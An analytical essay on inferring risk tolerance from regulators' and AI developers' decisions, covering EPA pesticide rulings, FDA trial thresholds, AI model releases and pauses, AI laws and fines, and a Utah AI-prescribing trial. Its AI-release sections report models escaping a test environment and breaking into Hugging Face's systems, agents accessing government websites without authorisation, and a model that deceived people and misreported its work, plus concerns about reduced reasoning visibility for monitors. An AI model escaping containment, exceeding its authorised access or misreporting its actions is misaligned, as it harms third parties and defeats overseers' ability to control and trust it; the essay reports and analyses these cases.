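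Other researchers judged the EPA more kindly. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* reports that a study of 110 sites found the agency balanced costs and benefits as far as the law allowed. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper found that the agency preferred burning contaminated soil to containing it, but at larger sites would pay only up to about $40 million more to burn it.

These findings are compatible, because an agency can respond to costs and still spend $100 million per cancer case prevented. Congress had told the EPA in 1986 to prefer permanent clean-ups, so some of the inefficiency was Congress's choice. Before calling the agency irrational, an analyst has to decide whether to judge it by how many cancers it prevented or by how well it followed its instructions.

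### Working backwards from a drug-approval rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a clinical trial in which an ineffective drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) started from the harm to patients of approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones, rather than from the FDA's decisions. They calculated the false-approval rate that would minimise the total harm and compared it with 2.5%.

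Montazerhodjat and Lo measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving an ineffective drug harms each patient by 0.07, the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. Rejecting an effective one does as much harm as the disease itself, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. They assumed that half of all new drugs work. They also counted the harm done during a trial, when some patients take a useless drug or everyone waits for a useful one. For each disease, they then found the best size for the trial and the best standard of proof.

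| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this standard, the FDA is much too cautious about drugs for the deadliest diseases and slightly too permissive about drugs for milder ones.

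The conclusion about milder diseases depends on the size of the trial. A larger trial makes both kinds of mistake rarer, so it can use a stricter standard. With a more conventional 1,005 patients in each half, the same assumptions about the harm of each mistake would make the best false-positive rate for prostate cancer about 6%, which is looser than the FDA's rule. Montazerhodjat and Lo's complaint about such diseases is therefore largely that the trials are too small.

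The calculation also runs in reverse, from the 2.5% rule to the costs that would justify it. Suppose a trial would detect an effective drug 80% of the time. A result that only just passes is then 4.8 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. If the chances were even before the trial, the drug now has a 1 in 5.8, or 17%, chance of being ineffective. A regulator that approves this drug, but nothing with weaker evidence, has a risk tolerance of 17%. By the release rule, it counts approving an ineffective drug as 4.8 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. In general, this ratio is

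L/B = exp[(z_α² − z_β²) / 2],

where z_α is 1.96 for a false-approval rate of 2.5%, and z_β depends on the trial's power, the chance that it detects an effective drug.

| Power of the trial | z_β | Implied cost of a false approval relative to a false rejection | Implied risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 4.8 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.8 | 36% |

By Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures, a false rejection for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad as a false approval, so the tolerance should be 91%. Every tolerance in the table is far below that. The rows also differ from each other, even though the FDA's rule is the same in all of them. When a company recruits more patients, its trial has more statistical power, and the formula then makes the FDA look more tolerant. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that the ratio of costs should not depend on the size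 of the trial.

The assumption about how many drugs work matters just as much. If 60% of new drugs for pancreatic cancer worked instead of 50%, the best false-approval rate would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. An FDA official who thought that most such drugs fail could share Montazerhodjat and Lo's view of the harms and still want a much stricter rule.

The FDA has also long required two successful trials, although its leaders have recently discussed accepting one, according to Berry Consultants' *SIGMEDD*. A drug that only just passed two independent trials with 80% power would have about a 4% chance of being ineffective, compared with 17% after one such trial. An analyst who inferred the agency's risk tolerance from the 2.5% rule alone would therefore greatly underestimate its caution.

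In practice, the FDA does not apply the rule mechanically. *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek) cites a survey of 912 applications, which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning. It approved some drugs on a second review because it had reinterpreted the old evidence. In February 2026 it refused to review an influenza vaccine from Moderna, then reversed the decision a week later. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 also drops the fixed limit on false approvals for trials that formally use substantial earlier evidence, and lets companies propose criteria based on risks and benefits. If they do, the criteria might show more directly how much risk the agency will accept for each disease.

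### What made these estimates possible

Cropper and colleagues could estimate a price per cancer case because the EPA had made many similar decisions. It judged all 245 uses under the same law, by the same procedure and for the same kind of harm. The risks ranged from negligible to a 1 in 10 chance of cancer for some workers who used ethylene dibromide, so the analysts could see how the agency responded to different levels of risk.

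The EPA had also published risk figures, in the same units, for both the uses it kept and those it cancelled. The figures were often too high, but officials had them when they decided, so analysts did not have to substitute their own estimates. For air pollutants, the agency also listed the options it had rejected, with the cost of each and the number of cancers that would remain. This kept Van Houtven and Cropper from wrongly assuming that the agency had considered options it never had.

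Finally, the EPA had to record its reasons. Its documents set out the case for and against each use, and the public docket listed everyone who had commented. But until 1985 the agency did not have to disclose its meetings with interested parties, so Cropper and colleagues could explain only its final decisions, not its proposed ones.

Even these documents rarely gave the risks and benefits of each restriction the EPA placed on a pesticide, such as making workers wear protective clothing. Allowing a pesticide with added restrictions was the agency's most common decision, made in 52% of cases, and Cropper and colleagues had to count these cases as simple approvals. Their estimates therefore describe when the agency would ban a pesticide, but not how much safety it required of the ones it allowed.

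## What AI developers' release and funding decisions reveal

AI developers have documented their decisions much less fully than the EPA. No company has published a probability of harm for both the models it released and those it held back, so analysts cannot calculate a price per case as Cropper and colleagues did. For each decision, they can still ask what danger the developer reported, what alternatives it had, what it chose, and what limit that choice implies for its risk tolerance.

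The table does this for nine decisions. In the last column, "the risk" means the probability of harm that the developer itself believed in.

| Decision | Danger the developer reported | Main alternatives | Choice | Implied tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (February 2019) | Mass-produced fake news and spam | Publish everything or nothing | Published it in stages over nine months | Below the risk of publishing everything at once |
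| OpenAI, GPT-4 (March 2023) | Probably unable to copy itself and gather resources, but not certainly | Do more research first | Released it | Above the risk |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Substantial help with cyberattacks | Wait for stronger safeguards | Released it and sped up work on safeguards | Above the risk |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Possible help with biological weapons | Keep the old safeguards, or hold back | Released it with stronger safeguards | Above the remaining risk |
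| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Release to everyone or to nobody | Gave it to selected partners | Below the extra risk of a general release, for the extra benefit |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Similar skills | Keep it for partners | Released it with filters | Above the risk left by the filters |
| OpenAI, training runs (August and September 2026) | Models entering outside systems | Carry on | Paused twice | Below a limit set by the cost of pausing |
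| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Able to attack well-protected systems unaided | Hold back for longer | Released it with safeguards | Above the remaining risk |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work | Release it | Dropped it and kept selling GPT-6 Astra | Below the extra risk, for the gain from an update |

No developer published its p, so none of these limits is a number. Anthropic came closest with Mythos Preview, calling the catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The limits also hold only if danger was the reason for the decision. A company might hold back a model because it lacks the computers to run it, wants attention or fears lawsuits.

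### GPT-2 and the low cost of waiting

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing fairly convincingly, and released only the smallest of its four versions. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, said the world needed time to prepare, according to Mint. OpenAI released a larger version in May, another in August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

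Computing capacity can't explain the delay, because people who wanted to use GPT-2 would have run it on their own machines. Publicity may explain part of it. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger, and a model supposedly too dangerous to publish attracted far more attention than an ordinary research paper. But getting that attention didn't require a long delay, because OpenAI could have had the headlines in February and published the rest in March.

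Even if caution was the only reason, the delay reveals little about OpenAI's risk tolerance. The company wasn't selling GPT-2, so it gave up almost nothing by waiting, and even a developer with a high risk tolerance would wait if it gave up nothing by doing so. OpenAI also could not take the model back once people had copied it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it.

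### Two warnings in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with new protections against theft of the model and attempts to bypass its restrictions. According to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic had found a substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for stronger safeguards, but could not rule this out.

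Two months earlier, Google had released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Newman and colleagues, the company reported that the model had passed an early warning level for help with cyberattacks, and that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. Google released the model and accelerated its work on safeguards.

The two companies were following different rules and responding to different dangers, which may explain why Anthropic looks more cautious here. Anthropic's rules required stronger safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, while Google's alert was meant to give it time to prepare before a model crossed one.

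Fear of fines probably does not explain Anthropic's choice, because California's law on safety frameworks did not yet exist. Concern for its reputation is a more plausible explanation, because Anthropic had publicly promised these safeguards. A developer that cared only about keeping customers and staff might therefore have made the same choice.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It offered the model to more than 40 organisations for cybersecurity work only, according to *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026). Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

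A shortage of computing power may help explain why Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it does not explain why Anthropic forbade its partners to use the model for anything except cybersecurity. Anthropic was short of computing power at the time. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks and said it would restore the model when it had enough capacity. Mythos Preview cost customers more than twice as much as Fable 5 for the same amount of text, so it may have been too expensive to run for everyone. If computing power had been the only constraint, however, Anthropic could have charged a high price or kept a waiting list.

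Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive. Mint points out that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to gain if people thought it was brilliant. The company offered to pay the first $100 million of its partners' costs, but planned to charge them five times the price of its previous model later. But the danger was real. Anthropic said Mythos had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Google, a direct competitor, also joined the programme, and it would have had little reason to join a publicity stunt. Anthropic may have been motivated by both the danger and the publicity, since a real danger can still be good publicity.

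Legal exposure seems less important. Anthropic said that its scaling policy did not require the decision, so it was not avoiding a penalty for breaking its own rules. It may have feared lawsuits if criminals used the model, but there is no public evidence that this influenced the decision.

If caution was the main motive, Anthropic was buying time, since Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities within six to 18 months. Anthropic explained at the launch that by June it had also added filters that passed questions on some topics to a weaker model. If the stakes were the same in both months, its risk tolerance lay between the risk without these filters and the risk with them. Anthropic has not published an estimate of either risk.

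### OpenAI's pauses and the model it dropped

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI had also found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework.

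Legal risk may have contributed to this decision. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. By then, California could fine a company for violating its own framework. OpenAI also risked losing staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. An executive who did not believe in the danger might still have paused to keep researchers.

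Knowing how much the pause cost OpenAI would help set an upper limit on its risk tolerance, but outsiders know little about that cost. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher figure is about 0.001% of the $1.25 trillion valuation the company is seeking. The delay to research probably cost far more than the computing power.

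Suppose a model's benefit is spread evenly over a year and the pause delayed it by two weeks, losing about 4% of the benefit. By the rule for safeguards, OpenAI's tolerance must be below d/0.04, where d is how much it thought the pause reduced the probability of harm. OpenAI has not published d. The limit is 2.5% if d was 0.1 percentage points, but 50% if d was 2 percentage points, which hardly restricts what OpenAI's tolerance could be.

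Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents but said in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. As Axios explains, OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, while Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. Anthropic may therefore have thought its remaining risk was lower, so its decision doesn't show that it tolerated more risk than OpenAI. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments that month, so the two companies' responses differed less than their announcements did.

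On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes some evidence of the risk that remained. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Other safeguards would have had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI judged that the safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

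OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press (2026). On 28 September it announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model deceived people more than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

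These faults also make a model a worse product, so OpenAI could have dropped it without thinking about catastrophic risk. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. The announcement was also well timed, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI might also have been liable if a customer's agent had entered someone else's computer system.

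OpenAI was also short of computing power. Earlier that month, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A shortage could explain a slower launch, but not why the company found fault with the new model's honesty.

By refusing to release the update, OpenAI probably gave up only a few weeks of whatever it would have added. The company kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Suppose a developer values a leading model at 1 and counts a serious harm as a loss of 19, so it would accept a risk of up to 5% to release the model. For an update worth 0.01, it would accept an extra risk of only about 0.05%.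 This developer would release the original model at a 4% risk and refuse the update at an extra risk of 0.1%, without becoming any more cautious.

### Releases despite doubts or hurried tests

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but that fully characterising the risks would need further research. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares this to the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had concluded that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere and recommended more work on the question, but the test went ahead. Both decisions show that people were willing to act before settling a doubt about a catastrophe, but not how large that doubt was.

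Hurried testing can be more revealing, because it shows how much delay a developer will accept to learn about risks. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In the earlier example of inverse reinforcement learning, releasing without an easy and useful test was strong evidence of a high risk tolerance. But a developer might also rush if it thought further tests would not change its decision. OpenAI may have thought this about GPT-4o, which was not much more capable than the model it was already selling.

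GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and some researchers worry that this makes such models harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI said it had not intended this. Its decision to release the model anyway shows that it accepted whatever extra risk it thought came from seeing less of the model's reasoning.

### Models kept inside the company

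A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced that it would withhold the model. Before they began, Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to make sure the model would not damage its internal systems.

In August, Anthropic disclosed another unreleased model, Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. The company had no plans to release it but used it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks, and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

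Withholding a model prevents most outsiders from misusing it, but the model itself could still take harmful actions. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during testing. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by a model as a danger during internal development as well as after release.

Suppose that a developer gains a benefit of 0.3 from using a model internally, with a 0.5% risk of harm. Selling the model as well raises the benefit to 1 and the risk to 4.5%. The harm would be a loss of 19 in either case, so the developer would tolerate a risk of up to 5% for the full benefit. On average, internal use alone is worth 0.20, selling the model as well is worth 0.10 and abandoning it is worth nothing. The developer will therefore keep the model internal, even though the 4.5% risk of selling it is below the 5% tolerance. An analyst who mistook this for a decision to abandon the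 model would wrongly infer a tolerance below 4.5%.

### When staff and executives disagree

Citing more than two dozen sources, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to Business Today, some employees thought researchers could still fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that employees also felt executives did not understand how severe the risks were and worried that executives would choose profits over safety.

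These complaints differ because out-of-touch executives have too low a p, while executives who put profits first have a higher p* than their staff. Either could lead to the same release, so staff may not be able to tell from a release which kind of executive they work for. An analyst who combined a safety researcher's risk estimate with an executive's decision would infer a tolerance that neither person holds.

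The sources were anonymous, and people who talk to journalists are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says the Axios article included no reply from executives to the charge about profits. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back a model "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

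The disagreement dates back to at least June 2024, when a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). The group also objected to agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising OpenAI. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that experts at several companies were warning of rising dangers and that some had resigned in protest. By August, OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had left, though people leave for many reasons.

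### Spending on safety

Companies also reveal their priorities when they divide staff and computing power between safety and other work. OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and that the team never came close to receiving 20%.

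The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of what it had at the start is only 2% of what it has at the end. But OpenAI broke even this promise. It had the computing power and chose to use it for something else, which suggests that its executives valued the team's research less than their public statements implied.

It does not follow that they cared less about the danger, because what a company spends on safety also depends on how well it expects the spending to work. Suppose a project would bring a benefit of 1 and starts with a 10% risk of harm, and that spending s on safety reduces the risk to 0.1e^(−ks). The parameter k measures how effective the spending is. A developer who weighs outcomes by their averages should spend

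s = ln[0.1k(B + L)] / k.

| Developer's tolerance | Share of the remaining risk removed by each 1% of the benefit spent | Best amount to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 5.3% of the benefit |
| 0.5% | 63% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 39% | 9.2% |

The developer in the last row has ten times the risk tolerance of the one in the middle row, but it spends more on safety research because it expects each dollar to achieve less and so needs to spend more of them. But a developer that thought safety research was useless would spend nothing on it, however worried it was.

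Staff numbers have the same weakness, and others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the 2024 letter, told Fortune that year that the number of people there working on the long-term dangers of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Some of them had resigned, so the fall partly reflected their own attitude to risk rather than OpenAI's. Companies can also classify the same work in different ways. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions counts as safety work but also makes the model easier to sell.

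Spending on a specific safeguard is easier to interpret. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring for harmful behaviour used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. An analyst could combine the cost of that computing power with an estimate of how much the monitoring reduces the risk to calculate an upper limit on OpenAI's risk tolerance.

### The decisions outsiders never see

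Outsiders see almost every major release, but they learn that a company has withheld a model only if the company announces it or someone leaks it. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research, but said so only later. An outsider's record from the time would have missed that decision.

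An analyst who knows what fraction of refusals become public can correct for the missing ones. Suppose the earlier developer, with an intercept of 2, a slope of −40 and a tolerance of 5%, has only one refusal in ten made public at every level of risk. The odds of release in the public record are then ten times the true odds. The estimated slope is still −40, but the intercept rises by ln 10, or 2.3, to 4.3. This raises the estimated tolerance to 10.8%, more than twice the true value. Subtracting 2.3 from the intercept would correct the estimate, but nobody outside the companies knows the real fraction.

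Companies also choose which refusals to announce. They have good reason to publicise a refusal that makes them look responsible and to keep quiet about one that would reveal an embarrassing failure. If they mostly announce refusals to release very dangerous models, the estimated slope will be wrong as well.

Some unreleased models were never candidates for release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions, including Model 2, that it does not intend to release. Counting each of these as a refusal to release would make the company look far more cautious than it is.

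The public record of dangers is also incomplete. According to Report's *Axios* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of Axios' reporting, in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from the previous few months and had not disclosed many of them. If a developer knew about more problems than the public did when it released a model, it probably believed the risk was higher than outsiders assume, so the release showed a higher risk tolerance than they would infer.

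The evidence is strongest for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both released models despite risks they did not consider negligible and held models back when their own tests revealed a specific danger. Rival explanations only partly account for the decisions to hold models back. But the delays were short: about nine months for GPT-2, two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and less than four weeks between OpenAI's announcement that it was slowing Astra and the model's release. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, but it released the successor within two months. Neither company permanently gave up a capability in any of these cases. The decisions therefore suggest that both companies will accept weeks or months of delay to reduce a danger they can demonstrate, but they do not show whether either would give up a year's revenue. The decisions covered here do not establish an upper limit on Google's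 risk tolerance.

### Disbelief or indifference

Critics often argue that people who keep building AI must either not believe it is dangerous or not care. Many executives say neither is true. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), they increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and they want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone.

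Besides the race, another reason to doubt that stopping would make the world safer is that AI might save humanity from many other threats. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave this reason in 2023 when he wrote that he would accept up to a 2% probability of human extinction from AI. He calls this limit a "Faust parameter", and Häggström discusses it. Whether or not 2% is reasonable, Aaronson believes in the danger and has weighed it, so the critics' argument does not hold as a general rule.

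The record also counts against the extreme forms of both accusations. A developer who thought there was no danger, or did not care about it, would pause training only for other benefits, such as good publicity or keeping staff. Such motives could explain any one of these decisions, but they less convincingly explain all of them, from Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos to OpenAI's two pauses. Complete indifference to extinction is also unlikely because the developers would die too.

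Milder versions of the accusations are still plausible. Executives may believe the risk is lower than they say in public, or persuade themselves that it is low when a model is valuable. They may also give too little weight to the lives of strangers. Every delay on record was short enough that such executives could have accepted it.

Häggström argues that even a sincere and worried developer could have no right to put others at risk. He compares a developer to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but AI companies have not obtained democratic consent for the risks they impose on everybody. Häggström thinks they should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

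People may also continue because they consider each release separately. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one too. After 35 such releases, extinction would be more likely than not. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, a developer would have to limit the risk from each one to about 0.06%. Someone who believed in the danger, cared about it and wanted to stay below 2% could therefore accept a much higher total risk by approving one model at a time.

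## What AI laws and permits reveal about governments

Most governments have passed only a law or two on AI and issued a few permits. None has made hundreds of similar decisions about AI, as the EPA did about pesticides. Laws that let developers define acceptable risk reveal almost nothing about a government's own risk tolerance, and fines reveal only a little more. Permits that loosen in stages reveal the most, because officials have to decide how much evidence is enough before they relax supervision.

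### The European Union leaves the limit to developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety rules require each developer that signs to write its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if the model meets them.

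For each main risk, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one beyond what the model can do. It must then justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests miss something or attackers get around its safeguards. If a model does not meet the criteria, the developer must restrict or withhold it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

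This process does not require a figure for the acceptable probability of harm. Developers must estimate probability and severity, but they may use words such as "moderate". The evaluator METR wrote a template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). One of its tiers begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR notes that the code does not prescribe these tiers. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI set numerical limits in 2025. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test. xAI can measure its models against these limits, but, like capability thresholds, they do not limit the probability of a disaster.

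Developers with very different risk tolerances could all define measurable tiers and justify them, so the EU would reveal its own tolerance only if officials accepted some criteria and rejected others. Officials have only recently had the power to do this. The rules took effect in August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could demand information, get access to models or order recalls. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger.

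Officials will know more than outsiders because developers that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. If the office published its reasons for rejecting such a report, analysts could infer an upper limit on the risk it tolerates.

### Which developers a law covers

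The EU's strictest rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that covered every leading model in mid-2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Legislators use computing power because they can measure it before anybody has tested the model, so the difference does not mean that California tolerates ten times as much risk.

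Revenue thresholds are even less closely related to risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If two companies released equally dangerous models, the law would cover a company with $600 million in revenue but not one with $400 million. Legislators presumably wanted to spare smaller companies the paperwork, and did not consider a catastrophe caused by a smaller company more acceptable.

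A veto looks more like the yes-or-no choices in the release rule. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, including the ability to shut a model down. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing. Newsom may have become more cautious, or his risk tolerance may not have changed. A precaution is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it costs, so a governor with the same tolerance throughout could reject an expensive bill and later sign a less expensive one. Newsom also objected that SB 1047 targeted only the largest models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous. We can't infer how much risk he would accept from that objection, because it concerns how much the bill would reduce the risk.

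### What a fine implies

The RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a fine should depend on both the harm an offence does and the chance of catching the offender. If the fine is F and the probability of having to pay it is q, a company that thinks only about money will break the rule whenever it gains more than qF. To make the company take the whole harm H into account, the fine should be H/q.

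Suppose New York catches one violation in four. The expected fine is then $250,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million earns in a little over four hours. Suppose also that hiding an incident raises the probability of a $1 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 million, so by Becker's rule the fine should be $40 million. An analyst who worked backwards from the actual fine of $1 million would conclude that New York counts only one-fortieth of the harm.

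That conclusion would be wrong, because victims can also sue. If the company expected to pay for the whole catastrophe, hiding the incident would add $10 million to its expected costs, 40 times the fine. Legislators may therefore have left most of the deterrence to the courts, although lawsuits deter less when the damage could exceed what the company owns.

Laws are also compromises. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to $1 million before signing the bill that December. The dollar value that the fine implied for the harm fell by 90% in six months, although nobody had found that AI was safer to the same degree.

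Fines are also a poor way to compare governments' risk tolerance. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times New York's. A law can also make violations more costly without raising the fine. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If these audits raised the chance of catching a violation from 25% to 75%, the expected fine would triple.

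### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah normally allows only licensed clinicians to prescribe drugs, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a limited trial if the responsible agency agrees. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year trial of software that prescribes acne treatments. The software examines the patient's medical history and a scan of their face, then chooses from eight creams and gels.

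HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physicians' supervision of the software loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the software prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

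We can calculate what these reviews could detect. If the software makes errors at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − r)^n. The highest error rate that a perfect record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 100 patients, the limit r is about 3%, so the software could make no errors in the first stage and still have an underlying error rate of one patient in 33. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be 0.6%. The table gives the chance that reviewers see at least one error, if they recognise every error in the cases they review.

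| True error rate | Within the first 100 patients | Within the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

The early stages are good at finding common mistakes but would probably miss a rare and dangerous one. The monthly checks would be slow to find it. If the software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is dangerous, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it, so physicians would take ten months on average to come across the first.

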